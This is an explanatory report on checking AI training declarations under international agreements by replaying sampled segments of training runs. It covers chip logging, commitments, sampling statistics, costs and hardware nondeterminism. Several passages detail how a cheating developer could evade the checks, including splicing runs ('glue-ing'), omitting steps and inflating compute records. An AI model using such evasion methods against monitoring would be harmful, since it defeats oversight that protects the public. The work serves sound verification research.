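# Feasibility Objections to Verifying International AI Agreements by Replaying Training Runs

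## How replaying a training run would check a declaration

An inspector could check a state's or company's account of how it trained an AI model by replaying parts of the training run. The developer would keep records during training. Afterwards, the inspector would pick a few stretches of the run at random, repeat the computation from the records and compare the results with those the developer recorded. No agreement in force uses this method, but researchers have proposed it for a future international agreement on AI, where it would play roughly the role that inspections of enrichment plants play in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

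The UN's Scientific Advisory Board wrote in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify directly, and it named computing power as one of the most promising things to check instead. Watching a data centre from the outside also reveals little, because a harmless model and a dangerous one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data, as Yonadav Shavit noted in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). An inspector who wants to tell them apart has to learn something about the computation itself.

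### Training, checkpoints and hashes

A model of the kind at issue consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. In each training step, the chips compute the model's output on a small batch of examples, measure the error, and calculate the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would affect that error. They then shift all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A large run repeats this step thousands or millions of times over weeks or months, on many chips at once.

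The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Common optimizers, such as Adam, keep running averages of past gradients for every weight, so the change at one step depends partly on the steps before it. The weights and the optimizer's stored values together make up the training state, which is everything about the model's progress needed to continue the run. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state at one moment, and a segment is the stretch of training between two checkpoints. Loading a checkpoint and feeding in the same batches with the same settings produces almost the same next checkpoint. The match is inexact because chips round their results slightly differently from one run to the next, and much of the engineers' objection is based on these differences.

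Running a finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed while the model turns a user's request into an answer. The same chips can do both training and inference.

The remaining component is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string. A developer can therefore give an inspector the hash of a record without revealing the record, then hand over the record much later, and the inspector can confirm that nobody altered it in between. A hash used this way is called a commitment.

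### Shavit's proposal

In Shavit's design, the prover is the state or developer whose training run is being examined, and the verifier is the state or body examining it. Shavit assumes that the prover is a covert adversary, meaning it will cheat only if it can still appear honest. This makes the verifier's task much easier, because the verifier only has to make detection likely enough that cheating is not worth the risk, rather than make cheating impossible.

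A verifier could use this design to check compliance with quite different rules. An agreement might cap a run's total computation, bar certain training data (Shavit's example is cyber-exploit code in a language model's training text), or forbid training a model past a given score on an agreed test. It might also limit the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task. To check any of these rules, the verifier needs to know what went into the run.

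A large model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so each chip holds a slice of the weights, called a shard, and updates it at every step. In Shavit's proposal, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that the chipmaker signs, interrupts the chip at random moments, copies the shard to storage that the prover controls, and computes a hash of it. The hash stays in a part of the chip's memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and waits for an acknowledgement before resuming work. The timing must be random because a prover who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each recording. Recordings can also be rare. In Shavit's worked figures, each chip is recorded once every ten days on average.

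A recorded shard works as a fingerprint because a shard has a vast number of possible values, and a given combination of settings, random seed and data leads to very nearly one of them. Even with every number in the shard rounded to a single bit, there are far more than 2^1,000,000 possibilities.

The prover keeps a training transcript of every run, which Shavit writes as T = {M, D, W}. M is the settings needed to reproduce the run, including the seed that generates the random starting weights; D is the training data in the order of use; and W is a series of checkpoints. At first the verifier receives only hashes of these. Shavit suggests that the prover also commit to M and D before training starts, when it cannot yet know what weights the run will produce or when a chip will record them. This makes it very hard to invent a false transcript that matches the chips' records. He concedes that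 the method does not obviously carry over to online reinforcement learning, where the data are generated during the run. He also requires each run to begin from weights that a short seed generates. Otherwise, a prover could present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the one before had stopped.

Next, the verifier draws chips at random from a directory of who owns which chip. Governments would build the directory by tracking chips from the factory onward, which Shavit thought manageable because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with fine enough circuitry. An inspector visits the selected chip, or the prover ships it to a neutral site. The inspector checks its serial number against the directory, reads out the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit wants physical inspection because a prover with unlimited physical access to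 a chip can defeat its internal safeguards, but most ways of doing so leave damage. The proponents' case rests on an argument that, for very large runs, checking a small share of the chips is enough.

For every hash in the log, the prover must now produce the shard that yields it and the transcript of the run it came from. Shavit rules out testing the transcript by re-running all of training. The prover would not want to hand over its data and weights, the rerun would take as much computation as the original, and hardware noise would make the two runs diverge. A prover might still construct a false transcript that ends at the right shard.

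His way round the cost comes from proof of learning, a protocol that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to let the trainer of a model prove ownership of it. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W_i and W_{i+k}, which lie k steps apart. It loads W_i, runs the declared batches for those k steps, obtains its own result W′_{i+k}, and tests whether

‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖₂ < ε.

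The left side is the distance between the recorded and recomputed weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences for each weight. The tolerance ε allows for the noise and depends on the number of steps.

To keep the prover's secrets, all this happens on what Shavit calls a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. Later papers use the term "auditing environment". The prover loads the real transcript onto the cluster, which checks it against the earlier hashes, replays the chosen segments, and applies the agreement's rules to the data and the final model. Only the verdict leaves the cluster. Shavit expected that maintaining such clusters might prove "quite challenging", and suggested looking for tests that would need less computing on them.

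He did not present the design as finished. His prover is more dangerous than the forger in proof of learning, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than the run required. The design needs a protocol that accepts nearly every honest transcript and that no forger can pass without exceeding a stated, very large amount of computation. He defined such a protocol, called it proof of training transcript, and left its construction to others. Attacks had already defeated the original proof-of-learning check. Meanwhile, the verifier has one advantage, because the prover has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face. The verifier can keep its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods.

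### A run of four steps

The procedure is easier to follow with a model small enough to compute by hand. Suppose the model has one weight, w, and predicts y as w times x. The gradient is the error (prediction minus y) times x. The optimizer stores one value, m. At each step it halves m, adds the gradient, and then lowers w by a tenth of the updated m. Training starts at w = 1 and m = 0 and uses four examples.

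| Step | Example (x, y) | Prediction | Gradient | m | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | (2, 4) | 2.4 | −3.2 | −4.2 | 1.62 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 1.62 | −0.38 | −2.48 | 1.868 |
| 4 | (2, 5) | 3.736 | −2.528 | −3.768 | 2.2448 |

*Declaration and commitment.* The prover declares a run of four steps. Before step 1 it hands the verifier hashes of the settings and of the four examples in order. It saves checkpoints after steps 2 and 4 and hands over their hashes too. The firmware, at a moment of its own, logs a hash of the weight; say this happens after step 3. (With numbers this small an inspector could find the contents of a file by trying out candidates. A real checkpoint gives no such opening.)

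Some weeks later, the verifier asks for a replay of the segment between the two checkpoints. The prover gives the trusted cluster the first checkpoint (w = 1.62, m = −4.2) and the examples for steps 3 and 4. The cluster confirms that these files match the committed hashes, then runs the two steps.

The cluster computes 2.2448, or perhaps 2.2447999 if its chips round differently. The prover hands over the stored copy of the weight after step 3, and the hash of that copy must match the logged hash exactly. The replayed value only has to be close to the stored copy, so with a tolerance of 0.001 either result passes. Nobody hashes the replayed value, because even a tiny rounding difference would change the hash completely.

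Suppose the agreement forbids the example (1, 4), and the prover used it at step 3 while declaring (1, 2). The real run then reaches 2.068 after step 3 and ends at 2.4648. A replay of the declared examples ends at 2.2448, a gap of 0.22, so the check fails. The prover could anticipate this and file a false final checkpoint of 2.2448, and the segment would then replay perfectly. But the chip has logged a hash of 2.068, and the prover has no file containing 1.868 that gives this hash. The check therefore needs a record outside the prover's control, such as the chip's log, to link the declared run to the one the chip performed. Without such a record, a prover could compute a separate, compliant run for the files and hide the real one.

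The replay also needs the optimizer's value. If an honest prover had saved only the weight, the replay would have started from m = 0 and ended at 2.0138, too far off to pass. That would be a false alarm, a failed check on a run that the prover declared honestly. Shavit mentions in a footnote that checkpoints should include the optimizer state.

### What a match leaves open

A match supports a narrow claim, namely that the declared settings, data and starting checkpoint lead to the recorded result. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the verifier's problem into four parts:

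- whether declared models and outputs came about as the prover claims;
- whether the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require;
- whether the prover has accounted for all use of its known data centres;
- whether anyone has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Replay checks whether the models were trained as declared, but not whether the training complied with the agreement. If the agreement had forbidden the example (2, 5), the four-step run would be a violation even though the prover declared the example and the replay matched to the last digit. Finding the violation requires checking the declared data against the rule, which is why Shavit has the trusted cluster do both the replay and this check. Even a run that satisfies the rule may not be safe. Baker and colleagues point out that a limit on computation, or on the score in a risk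 test, needs a separate analysis of whether it addresses the danger that worried the parties.

A match also does not rule out an undeclared run, which the prover in the example could carry out on a second chip. Shavit relies on the chip directory and random inspections to catch such runs, but acknowledges gaps in both. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and he knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell training from other computation, so some chips would have to go without the logging. By 2023 manufacturers had also sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them without the security features his design needs. His guarantee therefore covers only the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor.

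Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use replay as one part of what they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier tests the registry by re-running some of the entries, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 chips working for 30 days supply 720,000 chip-hours. If verified entries account for 690,000 of them, the remaining 30,000 are too few for a forbidden run that needs 500,000. However, a prover can inflate the 690,000 by declaring a true run and overstating how long it took. Replaying a few segments shows that the computation is right, but not how efficiently the original chips performed it. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best efficiency that a given workload could reach among their open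 problems.

### Replay in later schemes

Replay has since become one component among several. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the cables between them, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They put partial re-execution in the sensor layer, where physically secured chips would repeat samples of the declared work and power readings would help show whether that work accounts for all the computing the data centre could have done. Each layer, fully built, should be able to verify compliance by itself, so a failure of replay would not defeat the whole scheme. They add that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been stress-tested.

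Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe unless governments stop or restrict its development. They call the mutually trusted computing infrastructure needed for re-running "a tall order", and treat physical access to data centres as a substitute for much of the missing technology. MIRI's *Summary* of their paper, from March 2026, still lists logging chip activity and re-running a fraction of it on mutually trusted hardware among the ways to show that no large training run is under way.

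Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China might agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes auditors at monitored sites that hold nearly all of a country's chips, so that each side can see what the other runs. The plan uses replay mostly to check that chips meant only for answering users' requests are doing nothing else.

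This is typical of the work of 2026, much of which replays inference rather than training. Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft, follows a single user's request from its entry into a monitored server to the auditing environment, where each side's computers recompute the answer and compare verdicts before anything leaves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the recording half of such a system, in which devices on the cables hash all traffic in and out of a data centre. It does not cover undeclared computing or the choice of which work to permit. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot for recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* names three claims that verification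 might support: that certain chips do only inference, that a data centre is serving a particular model which has passed its tests, and that training follows agreed code and data.

Only the last of these requires replaying training. The others are easier to test by replay because an answer to a request depends on fixed weights and a fairly short input. A training segment starts from a checkpoint that can run to terabytes, and it passes through many steps in which small differences may accumulate. A successful inference pilot is therefore some evidence that the recording, the hashing and the isolated room can work, but only weak evidence that anyone could repeat a segment of a frontier training run.

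Proponents of the method, mostly researchers in AI governance and computer security, argue that replaying a small random sample would be enough to deter cheating. Machine-learning engineers doubt that frontier training can readily be repeated. Chipmakers and AI developers object to putting recording functions into the chips, and arms-control specialists question whether such evidence would lead rival states to trust each other.

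## The proponents' case that a small random sample is enough

Replaying a whole training run would take as much computation as the run itself, so the method is practical only if a verifier can learn enough from replaying a small part. Proponents think it can, because a state that fears exposure will hold back even if the verifier would miss some attempts, and because the number of random checks needed to expose cheating does not grow with the number of records. This reasoning works well for inference, where each check takes very little computation. A check on training takes millions of times more and needs a stored copy of the training state, so the burden of checking depends largely on how much the prover can store and for how long.

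### Deterring a state that fears exposure

The argument about deterrence comes from cryptography. Before 2007, designers of protocols for parties who distrust each other mostly assumed one of two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, while a malicious party may do anything. Protocols that withstand malicious parties existed in theory for almost any computation, but very few ran fast enough to use. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) introduced the covert adversary, which is the kind of prover Shavit later assumed. Aumann and Lindell thought it described many business, political and diplomatic settings.

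Under their definition, a protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if the honest parties have at least probability ε of detecting any attempt to cheat. In their example, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation. The second party opens and inspects one at random, then uses the other. Tampering with one copy therefore has a one-in-two chance of being detected, so ε = 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. The weakest variant of the protocol needs only about twice the resources of one that assumes semi-honest parties.

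Replay has the same structure, because the prover commits to all its records before the verifier opens a few at random. Cankaya takes over the condition for deterrence, which is

d × L > G,

where d is the probability of detection, L is what exposure would cost the prover, and G is what it expects to gain by cheating. If exposure costs a state twenty times what it hopes to gain, any detection probability above 5% is enough.

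However, d cannot exceed 1, so when the gain is larger than the loss, no amount of sampling deters cheating. Aumann and Lindell did not assume that parties would avoid exposure however much they stood to gain. A government that expected a secret training run to give it a lasting military lead might accept near-certain exposure, and the verifier would then get a warning instead of compliance. Commercial schemes can fix L in advance. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for customers who pay an outside provider to train a model. The provider puts down a deposit that it loses if a check fails. The deposit has to cover the training cost the provider could have avoided, the auditors' pay and any private benefit from cheating. Rival states have no such deposit, so their loss depends on how the other parties choose to respond. Cankaya notes that deterrence also weakens if the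 prover can plausibly blame a failed check on a malfunction.

Proponents reply that the verifier can combine several detection methods and needs to catch a covert adversary only once. Cankaya concedes that a state could secretly rehearse an attack on a copy of the verification equipment, but a real attempt would still have to get past every detection method at once.

### The number of checks

Suppose that a share p of the prover's records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random. Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of finding at least one false record is therefore

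P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The total number of records does not appear in the formula. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, 300 checks are as informative about a billion records as about a million. Cankaya works out what different numbers of checks achieve:

| Checks, all clean | Upper bound on false share (95% confidence) | Chance of detection if 1% is false | Chance of detection if 0.1% is false |
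|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 100% | 99.995% |

If n randomly chosen records all pass their checks, the share of false records is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This means that if the share were higher, fewer than one audit in twenty would come back clean. The chance of detection grows with repeated audits. A prover that misreports 0.1% of its records has a 26% chance of being caught in an audit of 300, but a 95% chance over ten such audits, which together check 3,000 records.

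The formula holds only if the prover commits to its records before learning which ones the verifier will pick, every check of a false record reveals that it is false, and the records cover everything the chips did.

Shavit uses the same arithmetic to decide how many chips to inspect. In his version, p is the share of the prover's chips that took part in the forbidden run, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip logged at least one hash during the inspection period:

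p = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)).

H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, C is the number of chips the prover owns, f is the number of hashes logged per chip per day, and Tₘ is the inspection period in days. If each chip logs one hash every ten days and the inspection period is 30 days, the second factor is about 95%.

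Larger runs are easier to find because they occupy a larger share of the chips. For a prover with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, Shavit calculated that 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 operations, would take roughly 24,300 inspections. He also estimated that monitoring ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

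Replaying inference also takes modest computing power. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers a daily audit of 3,200 sequences, each 6,000 tokens (word fragments) long, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The audit would have a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records, and it would keep about three server processors busy. A pessimistic version, with ten times as many sequences, each much longer, would need about 275. Cankaya considers the requirement manageable even after allowing for a slowdown of tenfold or more from imitating another chip's rounding.

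Inference may even require little enough computing to check with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a prover show that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs. Generating these proofs takes far more computing than the computation itself. Cankaya uses a measured time of 803 seconds per proof on one graphics chip for a model of 13 billion weights. At that rate, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and a day without failures would put an upper bound of 0.028% on the non-compliant share of requests. Nobody has a comparable figure for frontier training. Shavit ruled out such proofs for that purpose in 2023 because they did not scale, and Su and colleagues still describe them as resource-intensive and hard to deploy for routine large-model training.

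### Why a training sample is so much larger

One sequence in Cankaya's inference audit takes about 1.2 × 10^15 operations, or roughly one second on an H100 at full speed. The verifier can use the same copy of the weights for every check.

If a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations has 100,000 steps, each step takes 5 × 10^21 operations, about four million times as many as the inference sample. Each check also starts from a different training state. The prover must have saved that state or be able to rebuild it, and must bring it into the auditing environment.

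This difference explains why two proponents appear to contradict each other. Cankaya writes that the computation needed for a given level of confidence does not grow with the amount of computing under supervision. Shavit expects the computation needed for verification to grow in proportion to the prover's total. Cankaya's claim holds when the unit of checking stays the same size, as a user's request does when a data centre's traffic doubles. If a developer makes a training run ten times larger but keeps the same number of steps, each step is ten times larger. The verifier still needs only 300 checks, but they take ten times as much computation.

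### A worked bill

Developers rarely publish the figures that would be needed for an exact estimate, so the following example uses round assumptions:

- The run takes 5 × 10^26 operations, in 100,000 steps over 100 days.
- The training state is 15 terabytes (TB). This would hold about 1.5 trillion weights at ten bytes each, two for the weight itself and four for each of the two running averages that Adam keeps.
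- The verifier draws 300 segments at random and replays each one from beginning to end.
- The auditing environment has 1,000 chips of the H100 class. Each can do 10^15 operations a second, Shavit's figure for 16-bit arithmetic, and achieves 40% of that in practice.

The prover can choose how often to save a checkpoint. The table shows three options, with storage in petabytes (PB, 1,000 TB) and exabytes (EB, 1,000 PB).

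| Checkpoint every | Segments in the run | Storage if the prover keeps everything | Share of the run replayed | Replay time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1,000 | 15 PB | 30% | about 12 years |
| 10 steps | 10,000 | 150 PB | 3% | 434 days |
| 1 step | 100,000 | 1.5 EB | 0.3% | 43 days |

Under these assumptions, replaying 0.3% of the run takes 1,000 chips about 43 days. That share is 1.5 × 10^24 operations, and the chips do 4 × 10^17 operations a second at 40% of their peak. Replaying a single step takes them about three and a half hours.

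Saving checkpoints ten times as often cuts the replay to a tenth but takes ten times the storage. The storage multiplied by the share of the run replayed always equals the number of samples times the size of the state, here 300 × 15 TB = 4.5 PB. Reducing both storage and replay requires taking fewer samples, shrinking the state, or not keeping every checkpoint until the audit.

The auditing environment also has to take in 4.5 PB of starting states, and another 4.5 PB if it compares every replayed weight with the recorded one. A prover that saves every step has to write about 175 GB per second for the whole 100 days. These figures don't include any slowdown of the original run caused by software that makes it repeatable.

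The estimate also assumes that the auditing chips are the same kind as the prover's. Chips of different designs round differently, and a verifier may have to use its own because it does not trust the prover's. In his inference study, Cankaya exactly reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia chips using software on ordinary processors, but he expects this method to require at least ten times as much computing. He did not test the backward pass, the part of training that calculates the gradient. If the same factor applied to training, even the option that needs the least computing would take 434 days on 1,000 chips, or 43 days on 10,000, and would use as much computing as replaying 3% of the run.

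Cankaya's system overview describes a way to avoid this extra cost. The verifier could use the same model of chip as the prover without trusting it. A small device that the verifier trusts would send the chip the inputs and compare its output with the recorded result. Because the device would withhold that result from the chip, a compromised chip would lack the information needed to fake a match.

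Su and colleagues tolerate the differences instead. Before training begins, they run the declared procedure on several kinds of chip and measure how far the gradients drift apart, then reject any segment whose gradients differ by more than that. In their tests on language, image and diffusion models, no attack succeeded, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. On Qwen3, an open language model, this interval cut storage and the data sent to auditors by a factor of 1,996 compared with saving every step.

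Their protocol adds 14.3% to the computation of unverified training, not counting the initial calibration. They put this at 4.75 times less than the extra computation of a method that enforces exact repetition, which implies an overhead of about 68% for that method. Their setting is easier than a frontier run. A customer has someone adapt an existing model, and often only a small set of added weights changes, so the state to save can be far smaller than 15 TB. The customer also publishes the training procedure and data, and the protocol does not keep data private during a dispute.

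### Keeping fewer checkpoints

Storage looks prohibitive mainly because the prover in the example keeps every checkpoint until the end. If the audit ran alongside the training, the prover could discard most of them. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking published training results, has the trainer commit to one epoch (one pass through the data) at a time. This cut peak storage from 2,312 to 140 megabytes for a small network of 300,000 weights, and reduced it by a factor of 5 to 17 across the models tested.

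In the worked example, this idea would cut peak storage from 1.5 EB to about 15 PB, while the share of steps replayed would stay at 0.3%. The run does 1,000 steps a day. The prover could save the state at every step, hand over the day's hashes in the evening, and wait for the verifier to pick three steps at random. It would then keep the states needed to replay those three and delete the rest. The replay would take the auditing cluster about ten and a half hours, so the cluster could keep up with the run.

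However, the verifier would lose the ability to return to old records, which Cankaya values because it forces a cheater to anticipate tests that nobody has written yet. The prover would also still have to write and hash 15 TB at every step.

A second option is to store a few checkpoints and recompute the other states on request. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes this for auditing fine-tuning by a company that keeps its model secret. Its method saves the weights and optimizer values at intervals and rebuilds missing states from the nearest stored one. In the example, the prover could save a checkpoint every 100 steps, which would take 15 PB, and commit to a hash of every step's state. When the verifier picked a step, the prover would rebuild its starting state by recomputing an average of about 50 steps from the last checkpoint. For 300 samples, this rebuilding would take about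 15% of the run's compute on the prover's own chips, and replaying the sampled steps would take another 0.3% in the auditing environment.

This option works only if the computation repeats exactly, because the rebuilt state has to match its hash. *Trusting What You Cannot See* recommends saving a checkpoint at every step for any part of the model whose computation does not repeat exactly.

The verifier could also replay less than a whole step. Cankaya points out that smaller units make random sampling more favourable, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* divides the model into blocks of layers so that an auditor can check one block at a time. The prover then also has to store the values that pass between blocks. In a frontier run, those values and the gradients that chips exchange create an enormous flow of data, and Cankaya expects that recording it would probably require sampling it too.

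### What 300 clean segments leave open

One percent of this run is 5 × 10^24 operations, nearly twice what Shavit lists for all of PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, so a bound of 1% is less strict than it may sound. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 samples. Even with a checkpoint at every step, the verifier would then replay 3% of the run, which would occupy 1,000 chips for 434 days.

Segment length matters as well, and the row of the table that takes the least compute is also the weakest audit. Suppose the prover uses forbidden data in 100 of the 100,000 steps, spread evenly over the run. If the verifier replays 300 single steps, it has a 26% chance of finding at least one of them. If it replays 300 segments of 100 steps, it is almost certain to find one, because a tenth of all segments contain a forbidden step.

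A careful prover would try to confine its lie to a single segment. Suppose it trains for 150,000 steps but declares only 100,000, to stay under a cap on computation. It declares the first 50,000 steps truthfully, leaves out the next 50,000, and presents the last 50,000 as the continuation of the first 50,000. Only the segment where the two parts join fails to replay. The chance that the verifier draws that segment equals the share of the run replayed, which is 30%, 3% or 0.3% in the three options. Saving more checkpoints makes this kind of cheating harder to catch.

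Baker and colleagues warn of a similar trick they call "glue-ing", in which a prover presents segments from different training runs as consecutive parts of one run. As a more viable countermeasure, they suggest applying tests that need little compute to every segment. One such test might measure how far the weights move between consecutive checkpoints, since a join between distant points in training would show up as a jump. The prover could spread the jump over many segments to hide it, but each of those segments would then fail to replay, and random sampling would probably find one.

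A prover might also forge a passing declaration without doing the declared run. To counter this, Baker and colleagues rely on compute accounting, which can limit the computation available for a forgery to about what the declared run needed. In the example, the prover would also have to explain what its chips were doing during the missing 50,000 steps. Without compute accounting, checking a small random sample of the declared segments does little to enforce a cap on computation.

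### What the prover would accept, and what would settle the cost

Cankaya expects that the added verification equipment must cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically and commercially acceptable. He thinks a much higher price would be sensible if it prevented a catastrophe. Shavit similarly argues that developers would accept an overhead of 1% of training costs much more readily than 20%. He also cites the history of arms control, where very strict verification measures may have made states less likely to comply.

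These ceilings are not quite comparable to the share of a run replayed. Cankaya's limit compares equipment prices and has to cover network taps, shielding and guarded rooms as well as the auditing chips. The comparison is therefore rough, but replaying 30% of the run would far exceed Cankaya's limit. Replaying 3% fits under 10% but not under 1%, and no longer fits under 10% if the auditing chips have to imitate the prover's at ten times the cost. Replaying 0.3% on chips of the same kind meets both limits if the prover can write out its state at every step and the verifier can audit during training. Proponents therefore have a plausible case that replaying training is affordable, but under much narrower conditions than for inference.

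The published measurements come from runs far below frontier scale. The largest networks in *SciCheck* had about 500,000 weights. Replaying ten segments took 0.38 seconds for one network that took 24.8 seconds to retrain, but 0.88 seconds for another that took only 7. The complete procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining because it includes its own full reference run.

A frontier developer could answer much of the question with a small experiment. It would save one training state and the next batch from a real run, give them to a separate cluster of about 1,000 chips, and measure how long it takes to load the state, repeat the step and compare the results. On the assumptions above, the replay itself would take an afternoon. Repeating it on chips of another design would show whether the tenfold penalty applies to training, which Cankaya's work leaves open. The developer would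 also need to report how many steps its runs have, how large the state is, and whether its storage could handle saving a checkpoint at every step.

No experiment can determine how many samples a treaty needs, because the number depends on how much undeclared training would matter. Cankaya lists as an open question what scale of covert training would defeat an agreement to slow AI development. If the parties could tolerate 1% of training being hidden, 300 checks would be enough, but they would need ten times as many if a hidden 0.1% could give one side a dangerous advantage.

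## The engineers' case that frontier training cannot readily be repeated

The cost estimates above assume that replaying a step gives a result close to the recorded one. Machine-learning engineers object that this is hard to guarantee for a frontier run. In practice, the result depends on the order in which the chips add numbers, as well as on the starting weights, the data and the settings. That order varies with the type of chip, the software version, the batch size and the number of chips in use.

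### Rounding and the order of addition

A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits, so it has to round almost every result, and the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but order can still change the total. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 comes to 16,777,216 from left to right, and to 16,777,218 if the chip adds the ones first.

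Training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and each number in their output is a long sum. A graphics chip (GPU) splits each sum among many threads, which are streams of instructions that run in parallel. Because the chip rounds as it adds, the split can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. One thread adding from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Two threads that take a pair each get 100 and 0.8, which combine to 101. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that this grouping affects the final bits more than anything else. On an Nvidia GPU, each thread first adds the values it holds, then the threads in a group of 32 combine their subtotals, and finally the groups combine theirs. A programmer who changes the number of threads to gain speed may therefore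 change the result.

Chips can also differ when they multiply and then add. If a chip keeps three digits and rounds after each operation, 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201 becomes 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. Many chips can also do both operations in one fused instruction that rounds only once, which gives 0.0001. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that compilers, the programs that translate code into chip instructions, choose between the two methods differently on different hardware. The researchers trained a small model so that outsiders could replay its steps exactly, and had to deal with two more differences. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Chips from different makers also generate different random numbers from the same seed.

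### Software that changes the order

Anyone who knows the order of addition can predict most of these differences. Cankaya ran common inference programs on rented Nvidia chips and got identical bits every time, as long as he kept the same chip model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of the AI model across chips. Two cards of the same model from different cloud providers also gave identical results.

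The exception was atomic addition, in which several threads add to the same place in memory in whatever order they arrive. That order depends on conditions such as heat and memory traffic, so two runs on the same chip can differ. Cankaya found atomic addition in inference only in certain routines for models that store their weights as integers to save memory.

Training has more such places. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, traces the problem mainly to the backward pass. Standard software for one type of attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to each other, uses atomic addition to collect gradients. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, several chips may also write to the same buffer on a receiving chip at once, and where their data lands in it varies from run to run. DeepSeek solved the first problem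 by giving each processor on the chip its own buffer and adding the buffers in a fixed order. It solved the second by fixing the order of the tokens beforehand and separating the buffers. Both fixes work, but engineers had to find each faulty routine and write a replacement.

Developers sometimes cannot rewrite a routine because the chipmaker keeps its code secret. Nvidia's library for matrix multiplication, cuBLAS, chooses a method based on the size of the matrices, but Nvidia does not publish the rule. A different batch size can therefore change the order of addition without the user knowing. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS throughout its software. Yang and colleagues instead worked out cuBLAS's arithmetic by experiment and wrote a substitute that matched it bit for bit on three recent Nvidia systems, except for a bug they found in the original. Other developers, and any verifier, would face similar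 work for every other closed library they depend on.

The source of a mismatch can also be hard to find. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a study of memory use in language models, reports that rerunning a reference computation produced the same bits at only 30% of positions. Using the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, did not help. The researchers traced the problem to one attention routine in cuDNN, another closed Nvidia library. When they disabled it, every position matched, even across machines, with no loss of speed. According to Yang and colleagues, PyTorch's deterministic mode stops with an error where an operation has no deterministic version, and it does not guarantee matching results across PyTorch releases or platforms.

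Automatic tuning makes the order of operations depend on timing measurements. A tuner compiles many versions of the same routine, times each on the chip and keeps the fastest. The versions all compute the same formula but may produce different bits, and a small difference in timing could lead two identical machines to keep different versions. Yang and colleagues built a checker that groups versions with identical results, so that a tuner can search within one group.

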